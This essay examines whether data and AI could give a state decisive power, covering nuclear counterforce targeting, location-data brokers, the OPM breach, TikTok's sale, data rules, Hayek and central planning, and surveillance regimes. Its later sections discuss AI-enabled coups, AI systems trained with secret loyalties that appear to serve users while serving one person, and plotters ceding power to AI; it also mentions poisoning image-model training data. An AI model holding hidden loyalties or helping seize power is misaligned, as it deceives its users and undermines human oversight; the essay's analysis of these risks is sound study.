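| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 10 | Chance of destroying all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

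Destroying 95% of targets would be remarkable in an ordinary war, but an attack on 100 nuclear launchers with that success rate would leave about five, each of which could destroy a city. Missile defences could stop some of their missiles, but if the defences had an 80% chance of intercepting each of five missiles, at least one would get through about two times out of three.

In practice, failures tend to happen together. An attacker that doesn't know about a tunnel might miss ten launchers at once. Such linked failures make the outcome even harder to predict, and a government can't rehearse the attack against its real opponent.

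The table also shows why small arsenals are more vulnerable, and why better surveillance can start an arms race. If a country with 10 launchers builds 90 more, an attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each launcher has a 37% chance of destroying them all, down from 90%. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes such a build-up as one way to offset better tracking, and reports that the United States, China and Russia were all spending much more on finding mobile missiles.

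A country can also build decoys. If it has 100 launchers and makes four convincing copies of each, an attacker has to hit 500 vehicles. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, pimpale thinks AI and satellites might find most launchers after they leave their bases, but notes that a country can build tunnels and decoys quickly. In peacetime, many launchers sit in their garrisons, where an old satellite picture may be enough to find them. A surprise attack would therefore have the best chance, unless the defender had enough warning to send the launchers out. A defender can also mislead the software that reads the images, a subject the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) has examined. Research on it includes radar-absorbing materials and ways to corrupt an AI model's training data.

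Submarines are even harder to find, because satellites can't photograph them deep under water. In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid reason to think that American missile submarines were becoming vulnerable. The objection matters because the United States, Britain and France have no mobile launchers on land and rely on their submarines to survive an attack. But it doesn't show that Russian or Chinese submarines are equally safe, and it doesn't address the argument about mobile launchers.

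The evidence so far suggests that a disarming strike on a large nuclear power would fail. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told 80,000 Hours that nuclear weapons have made it hard for states to impose their will on nuclear-armed rivals, although the weapons don't prevent all coercion. According to Rodriguez, who interviewed them, he and his colleague Nikita Lalwani argue that AI will have limited power to bring global dominance as long as second-strike forces survive.

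Better tracking could cause a disaster even if it didn't make a disarming strike possible. General Jack Shanahan, who once led Project Maven, warns that AI that reliably located submarines could make a government doubt its ability to retaliate (*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). Horowitz (2026) expects governments with such doubts to be more likely to use AI in dangerous ways, such as letting machines speed up decisions in a crisis. A government might do this because it wrongly believed its weapons were easy to find.

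### When weapons matter more than information

In an ordinary war, an army doesn't have to find everything, but it does need enough weapons to hit what it finds. Suppose that each day it finds 50 enemy vehicles and has 300 attack drones, and that destroying one vehicle takes three drones. It can destroy all 50 and have drones left over, so better surveillance would help. If it finds 200 vehicles a day, it can destroy only 100, and finding another 200 would achieve almost nothing. It then needs factories to build more drones more than it needs data, though better data could still help it pick the most important 100 targets or waste fewer drones.

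If an enemy replaces 80 vehicles a day, destroying 100 a day reduces its force by only 20 a day. Location data is therefore most useful against targets that the enemy can't replace quickly, such as a leader, a warship or an air-defence radar. It is also most useful in the opening days of a war, before the enemy has learned to hide. It is less useful against trucks, infantry and cheap drones in a war that lasts for years.

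*From Data to Victory* (Goldman and Grossman, 2026) argues that armies gain an advantage by collecting data, building models and getting those models into military systems, rather than by rushing to adopt AI. They must also make it harder for the enemy to do the same. By that standard, North Vietnam's buckets of urine were worthwhile, because they cost almost nothing and confused sensors that already had to be replaced every few weeks when their batteries ran down.

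## Can the holder keep rivals from getting equivalent data?

A rival that lacks a set of records can buy them, steal them, collect its own or work out the same facts from other information. The records give their holder an advantage only if all four are difficult. For example, an enemy without a spy or a satellite may still be able to find an army that has camouflaged its vehicles by buying its soldiers' phone locations from a broker.

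### From a weather app to a broker

Suppose a soldier lets a weather app see where her phone is. The app's developer may sell her location directly, often by including another company's tracking code in the app. Her location can also get out whenever the app shows an advertisement:

1. The app offers the space to an advertising exchange, which runs an automatic auction.
2. The exchange sends a bid request to potential advertisers, sometimes dozens at once. The request can include the phone's advertising ID, the time and the phone's precise location.
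3. The winner's advertisement appears on the screen, a fraction of a second after the auction began.
4. The losing bidders have also received the bid request, and can keep it.
5. A broker uses the advertising ID to join these records to others from the same phone, then sells the result.

Exchanges may forbid bidders from keeping the data, but the FTC says that few if any technical controls stop them. Some exchanges run tens of billions of auctions a day.

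In its *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2024), the FTC alleges that a broker called Mobilewalla kept bid requests from auctions it had lost, bought more locations from other brokers and sold raw coordinates with the advertising IDs attached. According to an FTC press release (2024), it collected more than 500 million IDs with precise locations in two and a half years. When it took on a new supplier, it typically checked the privacy disclosures of three to five apps, although some suppliers collected data from thousands.

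The FTC has since banned Mobilewalla from using auction data for anything except bidding, and from selling location data from military sites. But the order binds only Mobilewalla, and every other bidder in those auctions received the same data.

### American troops in the Middle East

In an April 2026 written answer to a question about the war with Iran, US Central Command told Congress that it had received "multiple threat reports" of adversaries using commercial location data "to target or surveil" American personnel in its region. The answer is attached to Wyden (2026), a letter from Senator Ron Wyden and 13 other members of Congress.

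The letter says that adversaries are using the data to target troops, while Central Command's answer says only "target or surveil" and doesn't name a country or an attack. This is good evidence that adversaries obtained the data and used it against American forces, but it doesn't show that the data helped anyone hit them.

Others had already shown how easy it would be to track phones from military sites. In 2016, a contractor showed American commanders that he could follow phones from special forces bases in the United States to an abandoned cement factory in Syria, reportedly a staging area. In 2024, an American broker gave journalists a free sample of 3 billion locations from 11 million devices. The journalists found 12,313 devices that seemed to have spent time at or near 11 military sites in Germany, and could follow some of them off base.

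The army, navy, air force and special forces now say they switch off the advertising ID on official phones. But location data from military sites is on sale even so, according to Wyden and Harrigan (2026), who asked the Pentagon's inspector general to find out why. They suggest that the services may have acted too late or not fully, that brokers may be able to recognise a phone without its ID, or that the data may come from personal phones. Central Command restricts location features on personal phones but doesn't ban the phones.

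Soldiers can also reveal a position without a broker. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post's *US military turns off location trackers on devices* mentions concerns that videos troops posted online were helping Iran target American bases.

### The theft of America's personnel files

Hackers can steal records that aren't for sale. In 2015, the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) discovered that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people, including the fingerprints of 5.6 million (OPM's *Cybersecurity Resource Center*). The files on applicants for sensitive government jobs could cover their debts, drug use, mental health and foreign relatives. In a separate theft, hackers took the personnel files of 4.2 million current and former government employees.

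American officials blamed China for the breach of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). The House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016) concluded that the breach was preventable and that OPM's leaders had ignored repeated warnings from the agency's inspector general.

Foreign Policy's *China Used Stolen Data to Expose CIA Operatives in Africa and Europe* reports that, around 2013, Chinese agents began to identify undercover CIA officers soon after they landed in Africa and Europe, sometimes as soon as they cleared passport control. Former officials believed that China had combined stolen personnel, health and travel records to identify them.

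Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016) reports that the hackers copied OPM's background check files in July and August 2014, so those files can't explain what happened in 2013. China may have used other data, since it had built databases of flights and passengers by about 2010. Most of the magazine's sources were anonymous, and they admitted they had no direct proof.

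Soon after the theft became public, Robert Knake argued in *The OPM Hack* that the United States could manage the damage because it knew what it had lost. For example, the CIA could keep exposed officers at home. He also thought people exaggerated the danger of blackmail, because he knew of only one American case since the Second World War in which blackmail had helped a foreign power get secrets. But he was writing before OPM confirmed the loss of the background checks. And if many CIA officers had to spend the rest of their careers at a desk, as he thought possible, China would still have gained a lot from the theft.

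### Why joined records attract thieves

Personnel records can expose people who are missing from them. War on the Rocks explains that some intelligence agencies didn't process their background checks through the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), so someone who claimed to be an ordinary diplomat but didn't appear in OPM's records might well be a spy.

Suppose an embassy lists 200 diplomats, 20 of whom are really CIA officers. A stolen file contains 170 of the 180 real diplomats and none of the officers. Of the 30 people missing from it, 20 are officers. The thief also has airline records, which show suspicious trips for 18 of the 20 officers but only one of the ten missing diplomats. That leaves 19 suspects, 18 of whom are officers. Neither source identifies the officers on its own, but combining them raises the share of officers among the suspects from 10% to 95%.

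Governments join files because it makes them more useful, and this also makes them more useful to a thief. Suppose three agencies each keep one file, and a hacker has a 10% chance a year of breaking into any one agency. If the break-ins are independent, the hacker has a 0.1% chance of getting all three files in a year. If the government puts all three in one database that is just as well protected, the chance is 10%. (Separate files aren't safer in every way, since the chance of losing at least one is 27%.)

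CSIS's *The Cybersecurity Risk at the Heart of Federal Immigration Enforcement* applies this argument to the immigration agency ICE, whose Palantir system combines number plates, utility records and biometric scans. Bruce Schneier's *Testimony to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform* (2025) makes a similar complaint about DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. He said its staff had bypassed security measures while combining data from several agencies.

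### Jogging routes and satellite pictures

A rival may not need the original records. In late 2017, the exercise app Strava published a world map of the routes its users had run and cycled. The map showed brighter lines where more people had exercised, without naming anyone. In January 2018, an Australian student, Nathan Ruser, pointed out that it revealed military bases. Routes in London or New York merged into a blur, but foreign soldiers' jogging routes stood out in the deserts of Syria and Afghanistan, where few other people used Strava.

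Removing names did not protect the bases, because the secret was where they were. Many were already visible in satellite pictures, but Strava's map also showed which ones were in use and which paths people took. The Pentagon banned location-sharing apps in operational areas later that year, according to CPO Magazine. Anyone could have saved a copy of the map by then.

Satellite pictures used to be much easier to control. In late 2001, the American government bought exclusive rights to pictures of Afghanistan from Ikonos, then the sharpest commercial satellite. This worked because Ikonos had hardly any competitors. Today, Planet Labs photographs most of the Earth's land about once a day, and several other companies sell sharper pictures of particular places.

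The United States can still put pressure on American suppliers. In March 2025, it temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images through an American government programme. It has much less influence over Chinese suppliers. In April 2025, the State Department accused the Chinese company Chang Guang Satellite Technology of supplying images that helped the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, attack American ships. The company denied it.

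Commercial pictures are a good substitute for secret ones when the target is an airfield or a factory, but they are much worse for finding a missile launcher that has had a day to move.

### The TikTok law

In 2024, Congress passed a law to ban TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. TikTok sued on free-speech grounds, and the Supreme Court ruled against it in *TikTok Inc. et al. v. Garland* (2025).

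The court found that the law was justified by the US government's fear that China would use TikTok's data to track federal employees, blackmail people and spy on companies. TikTok had more than 170 million American users and, with their permission, could copy everything in their phones' contact lists. Chinese law requires companies to help the country's intelligence services.

TikTok argued that China was unlikely to demand its data because China had better ways to get the same information. If so, the law protects very little. The court didn't decide whether this was true. It held that judges should generally defer to Congress's predictions about national security, and that the government may address a problem one part at a time. The court therefore upheld the law without establishing that it keeps equivalent data from China.

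The sale closed in January 2026. According to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026), the American software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investor MGX together own 45% of the new American business. ByteDance kept just under 20%. The new company is responsible for protecting American users' data, and Oracle audits it.

This should make it harder for China to get a continuous supply of data from TikTok, but ByteDance hasn't left completely. It licenses its recommendation algorithm to the new company, which retrains it on American data. Yicai's *TikTok Sets Up US JV With China's ByteDance Owning Largest Single Stake* reports that ByteDance's subsidiaries still run advertising and online shopping in the United States, and those businesses usually need some information about customers. The law requires a valid sale to rule out any "operational relationship"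 with the old owner, including cooperation on the algorithm, but it leaves the president to judge whether a sale qualifies. The deal largely resembles one that ByteDance had offered years earlier, which failed to satisfy American politicians, and differs mainly in who owns the company (Fortune, 2026).

### The Justice Department's rule on bulk data

A US Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 bans Americans from selling bulk sensitive data about other Americans to China, Russia, Iran and three other countries, or to companies and people tied to them. For precise locations, "bulk" means data from more than 1,000 American devices within 12 months, and "precise" means accurate to within 1,000 metres. The threshold is 100 people for human genomes and 10,000 for health or financial records. The rule sets no minimum for locations at listed government sites.

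The rule applies even if the seller has removed the names or encrypted the data, which is sensible because phone locations can easily identify people. The rule also covers data that passes through advertising auctions.

An American broker can still sell to a company in a country such as Cyprus, as long as the buyer promises in the contract not to pass the data on to the banned countries. A front company could break that promise. The rule does little to restrict foreign brokers that collect locations from apps themselves, and nothing to stop thieves. CSIS adds that no federal law makes brokers meet the government's cybersecurity standards, so a country that can't buy a broker's data may be able to steal it.

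The war with Iran began almost 11 months after the rule took effect, and Central Command still received reports of adversaries using commercial location data. The adversaries may have bought the data through a third country or used an older copy, and Central Command hasn't said which. The rule has probably made the data more expensive and harder to get, but it hasn't made it unavailable.

### China's controls

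China restricts data exports more broadly. Under rules from 2024, a company generally needs a government security review before it sends personal information on more than a million people abroad in a year. For sensitive information, which includes records of a person's movements, the threshold is 10,000 people. Any amount of data that the government has classed as "important" needs a review. Smaller transfers may need only a standard contract, and many routine ones, such as those made to book a foreign hotel, are exempt.

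These rules can hold back a foreign company. In January 2025, Elon Musk told investors that China wouldn't let Tesla take video from its cars out of the country for training, and the United States wouldn't let Tesla do the training in China. Tesla couldn't use its best source of data, so it trained on videos of Chinese streets that it found online, which were good enough to start with.

China can limit what foreigners learn about its people while it buys or steals data about theirs. The United States can't easily do the same, because its data brokers and advertising exchanges make money by passing data to others. China's controls still leave its own government able to demand data from companies, and they don't stop foreign satellites from photographing the country or foreign spies from hacking its databases.

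### What is hard to copy

Live data from a company's own devices is hard for rivals to match. A thief who copies a navigation company's database on Monday has to break in again to learn about Tuesday's traffic. A competitor would need millions of drivers of its own to collect equivalent data. The main danger is an intruder who stays inside the network. In the Salt Typhoon campaign, which came to light in 2024, Chinese state hackers got into American telephone companies, where an intruder can keep collecting new records until somebody notices.

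State records are hard to recreate because only a government can make everybody file a tax return or show a passport at the border. But stolen records can remain useful for decades, because people can't change their fingerprints, birthplaces or parents. Governments therefore have more to lose from one break-in than a company whose data is out of date within a week.

Classified sensor data is probably the hardest for a rival to get. Apps don't collect the sound of submarine propellers and brokers don't sell it, so a rival navy needs its own underwater microphones and years of recordings to learn which sound belongs to which submarine. A small country may never manage this, though another great power can. The holder also has to be careful how it uses the recordings. If its ships keep turning up wherever the submarines go, the other side may realise that someone can hear them and make its submarines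 quieter, much as Germany could have secured its ciphers if it had known about Ultra.

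## Could data become decisive if AI far surpasses people?

Submarine recordings and border records may be hard to copy, but no holder of such data has come close to dominating the world. The best case that data could become decisive depends on AI that is far better than people at almost everything:

1. Such an AI gets much more out of existing records than people or today's models can.
2. Only a few companies or governments have both the AI and the records.
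3. They foresee more than anyone else, and use each advantage to gain the next.
4. Rivals can't respond in time.

If all four steps are true, the holder could gain a decisive strategic advantage. Nobody has seen such an AI work through a country's records, so the case for each step is mostly argument, with some evidence from weaker AI, older computers and history. If each step had a 70% chance of being true and the steps were independent, there would be a 24% chance that all four were true. The chance could be higher, because an AI good enough for the first step would make the others more likely.

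### Getting more out of the same records

One AI is more data-efficient than another if it performs better with the same data. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) describes two effects of better data efficiency. The access effect lets people with little data build things that used to require a lot. The performance effect improves everyone's results, including those of the companies with the most data.

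They write performance as $f(d)$, where $d$ is the amount of data. If an AI also draws on other sources, such as simulations, performance becomes $f(d+c)$, as if everyone had received $c$ extra records. If it learns more from each record, performance becomes $f(ad)$, as if everyone had $a$ times as many records.

Suppose a small firm has 1 million records and a large one has 10 million, and their AI systems have error rates of 10% and 5%. These rates fit a learning curve with an exponent of 0.3 and no error floor. A system that succeeds at each task with probability $p$ completes $p/(1-p)$ tasks on average before its first mistake.

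| Change in data efficiency | Error rates, small and large firm | Tasks before the first mistake, small and large firm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% and 5% | 9 and 19 |
| Everybody gains the equivalent of 10 million records | 4.9% and 4.1% | 20 and 24 |
| Every record is worth ten | 5% and 2.5% | 19 and 39 |

Knowledge from other sources removes most of the large firm's lead. When each record is as useful as ten were before, the gap in error rates halves, but the gap in tasks completed doubles from 10 to 20. For a driverless taxi, the gap in tasks completed may matter more.

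Tucker and colleagues give other reasons why AI that needs less data might still favour big companies. A 5% rise in use is worth far more to a company with a billion users than to one with a thousand. Better data efficiency might also lift only the leader over the threshold at which a product becomes safe enough to sell. And if customers all choose the best product, improving doesn't help a smaller company that stays second. These arguments are theoretical, and the paper doesn't measure how often each applies.

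A very capable AI could make old stores of data almost useless for training. People can learn to recognise an unfamiliar letter after seeing it once, and an AI that learned this efficiently would have little use for a million labelled images. But even a very capable AI can't establish where a phone was last Tuesday unless something recorded a trace of it. Tucker and colleagues expect better AI to make the records a company already holds more revealing, which would give the company more reason to refuse requests to delete them. There is some evidence that AI can make old records more revealing, since a recent AI agent identified people by name in AOL's search log from 2006.

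However, the same AI would get more out of substitutes for private data. If it can tell from public photographs and card payments where someone slept, the phone records become less valuable. A private store is worth having for the information that nobody can work out without it, and the amount of such information could shrink as AI improves.

Some things may also be impossible to predict from any records, as the Fragile Families Challenge suggests for some events in people's lives. Forecasts of whole societies face a further problem if small errors grow. If the error in a forecast doubled every week, an AI that started with information about the world a thousand times more accurate than its rivals' could forecast only about ten weeks further ahead than they could with the same accuracy.

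However, whoever controls the AI may not need long-range forecasts. Finding a hidden submarine, for example, requires working out where it is now. A government can also make a prediction more likely to come true by acting on it, such as by arresting people whose actions might have proved it wrong.

In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) expect AI to affect how well states understand and adapt to a changing world. The paper draws on interviews with senior national security leaders, so it is better evidence of what those leaders expect than of how well AI can forecast.

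### Who would have both the AI and the records?

Google has both a leading AI model and records on billions of people. But many of the most revealing records belong to governments, hospitals and phone companies, which don't build the best models. In the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the government had access to the data and the company had the AI. *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, cites this dispute as a sign that the balance of power between AI companies and the American state is unpredictable.

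A government that lacks advanced AI could force a company to hand over its model, and a company that lacks data could steal the government's records if its AI were far better than people at hacking. But if an AI can steal almost any records, the advantage comes from having the AI, not the records. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* similarly warns that unequal access to AI-powered analysis could give some people much more knowledge than others.

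Exclusive records matter most when several rivals have equally good AI, because the records are then what sets them apart. But those rivals are also the best able to respond, which makes it harder for any of them to dominate. This is a serious problem for the idea that data alone could be decisive.

### Would the lead grow before rivals could respond?

Suppose a government foresees a copper shortage, buys early and spends the profit on satellites and chips, which help it foresee the next shortage. Its lead grows without limit only if it gains at least as much from each round as from the one before. Farboodi and Veldkamp's work suggests that the gains from better forecasts alone eventually shrink.

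Acting on foresight can also reveal it to others. Large purchases of copper, for example, raise its price, and everyone else can see from the price that something has changed. Britain had to disguise its use of Ultra, the intelligence it got from decrypted enemy messages in the Second World War, for a similar reason.

The loop could be stronger if the holder used its lead to build better AI, which then built still better AI. But that loop would depend mainly on chips and automated research, and records of people's movements and purchases would contribute little.

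In a 2006 paper, Nick Bostrom suggested that a country might use a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology to subjugate the rest of the world. The economist Bryan Caplan disagreed in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), writing that modern communications made it "highly implausible" that the first country could keep its monopoly long enough. The best open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by about three months, which gives his view some support.

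A short lead could become more important if AI speeds up research. If AI did ten years of research in one, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years at the old pace. But a rival doesn't need equally good AI to avoid defeat. It may have nuclear weapons that can survive an attack, and it can cut off some of the data by keeping phones away from its bases, or make the data misleading by putting out decoys.

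### Could AI run an economy from the centre?

A government that could direct a whole economy well from the center would have enormous power. Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no central authority could have the knowledge this requires. For example, a shipper knows which steamer is about to leave half empty, and a factory manager knows which machine is idle this week. Such facts change constantly, and official statistics lose many of them by grouping things that differ in location or quality.

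Prices let people use such knowledge without collecting it in one place. If a source of tin disappears, tin becomes more expensive and thousands of manufacturers use less of it, though hardly any of them need to know why.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens Hayek's case in two ways. It can record knowledge that used to exist only in people's heads, and it can process far more information than any manager. They model a company with $N$ branches, of which headquarters can keep track of $K$. Coordination by headquarters makes a branch manager's effort $\lambda$ times as valuable, and $\alpha$ is the share of its uncoordinated value that the manager could get without headquarters. If the branches are alike, central ownership is better whenever

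$$\lambda > \frac{N}{K}\left(1 + \frac{N+1}{N-1}\,\alpha\right).$$

Take a chain of 100 cafés with $\alpha = 0.2$. If headquarters can keep track of 50 cafés, this condition requires coordination to make a manager's effort 2.4 times as valuable. If AI lets headquarters keep track of all 100, 1.2 times is enough.

They also offer some evidence, mostly from shops. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to schedule each store's baking and free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite, and central managers decided what each store would stock. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to more than 40%. So computers can move decisions to the centre, but most of these changes came before advanced AI and had other causes too.

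Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that unwritten knowledge is often held at headquarters. A café chain's head office understands marketing and supply, while the staff follow a manual. AI could give an independent café owner the head office's expertise. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI did as well as teams without it. He also doubts that we can learn much about command economies from a model of companies.

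Even if AI can record what people know, people still need a reason to learn it. A manager may not bother to study local tastes if she expects headquarters to copy what she discovers and then perhaps replace her. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model includes this loss of motivation, but they think better coordination can outweigh it. In a dictatorship the problem is worse, because people are afraid to report bad news. Caplan gives the example of Stalin, who ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade.

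Minton argues in *The Hayekian knowledge problem is epistemic, not computational* that some of the information a planner needs doesn't exist until people trade. For example, a traveller may not know what she would pay for a window seat until someone offers her one. A planner could run experiments to find out, but that would recreate part of a market.

Everyone else would have AI too. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that machines could multiply the situations a planner must consider. A central AI might have to predict millions of other AI systems that change their plans in response to its plans.

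These objections make a fully planned economy unlikely, even with very capable AI. But a reader of the Cosmos Institute's blog points out that the economy could still become much more centralised. This would give large companies more power over their staff and smaller competitors. It wouldn't necessarily let one company control the rest, because Walmart's sales records help it run its own shops, not Amazon's.

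### Routes to power that need less data

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that a small group could use AI to seize a country. Coups have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to take part. An automated workforce would remove this obstacle. Someone could also give AI systems secret loyalties by training them to serve one person while they appear to serve their users.

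| Route to power | What it mainly requires | What records of people and places add |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Chips, electricity and money | Little |
| Automated workforce | AI and robots that can replace staff | Information on whom to watch or arrest |
| Secret loyalties | Control over how someone trains widely used AI | Little at first, though a disloyal AI inside a government could copy its records |
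| Mass surveillance | Up-to-date records and the means to act on them | Essential |

*Extreme power concentration*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls automated labour the main cause of concentrated power and ranks runaway AI research second. Neither depends much on holding records about a population. These claims are untested, since nobody has taken over a country in this way.

A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* objects that anyone who seizes power with AI has to trust it, because they can't easily use people to control the AI while using the AI to control people. The plotters might therefore end up handing power to the AI.

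Data could be much more dangerous when combined with an automated workforce. East Germany knew who its organised opponents were in 1989, but it wasn't willing to shoot at 70,000 marchers. Machines that followed every order would have removed the risk of soldiers refusing to fire, though someone would still have had to give the order. And without records, whoever controlled the machines might not know whom to arrest before a march began.

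### Could surveillance make a dictatorship permanent?

Past totalitarian regimes ended through outside force, resistance at home or a change in their values, according to *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the EA Forum. Data helps a regime most against resistance, but Caplan thinks better surveillance is unlikely to make such regimes last longer, because resistance seldom ended them. After Stalin, jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep the Soviet population afraid.

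Caplan thinks the Soviet Union and China changed because new leaders didn't want to continue as before, partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. So Caplan worries more about technology that helps a regime choose loyal successors, such as brain scans that reveal secret sceptics. An AI that reads everything an official has ever written might work as a crude version of such a scan, though this wasn't possible when Caplan was writing.

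Suppose a regime picks each leader at random from 500 officials, 25 of whom are secret reformers. An AI correctly flags 80% of the reformers and wrongly flags 20% of the loyal officials. If the regime rejects everyone flagged, 5 reformers remain among 385 candidates. The chance of choosing a reformer falls from 5% to 1.3% in each succession, and the chance of choosing at least one over ten successions falls from 40% to 12%.

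A test this poor would be useless for finding terrorists in a large population, but a dictator could tolerate rejecting 95 loyal officials. The invented 80% may be too high, though. Ambitious officials would know the AI was watching them and learn to seem loyal, and the AI would have few past reformers like Gorbachev to learn from. Even with this test, the chance that at least one reformer would take power over a hundred successions is 73%, so the regime would probably last longer but not forever. An AI that carried on a dead ruler's policies could avoid the problem of succession without records on anybody.

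Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within 1,000 years and last at least another 1,000. The estimate falls to 0.1% if the number of countries doesn't decrease, and rises to 25% if only one is left. Caplan admits that these figures involve guesswork, but they show that Caplan considers having other countries to compare with much more important than any single technology.

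Data is essential to a surveillance system that Bostrom describes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom considers the possibility that some future invention will let a few people destroy civilisation. Preventing this might require stopping every attempt, so everybody would wear a tag that recorded sound and video, and AI would monitor the recordings for signs of danger. According to a press article reposted as *Total Surveillance may be necessary to save humanity*, Bostrom estimated that $140 tags for everyone would cost less than 1% of the world's annual output.

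Bostrom told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". The paper gives a reason for stronger surveillance that other considerations might outweigh. The tags would have to provide live data on everyone. Bostrom also says this kind of protection would require far more effective policing and global governance. A tag could reveal someone building a weapon in a country whose government refused to let anyone in to stop them.
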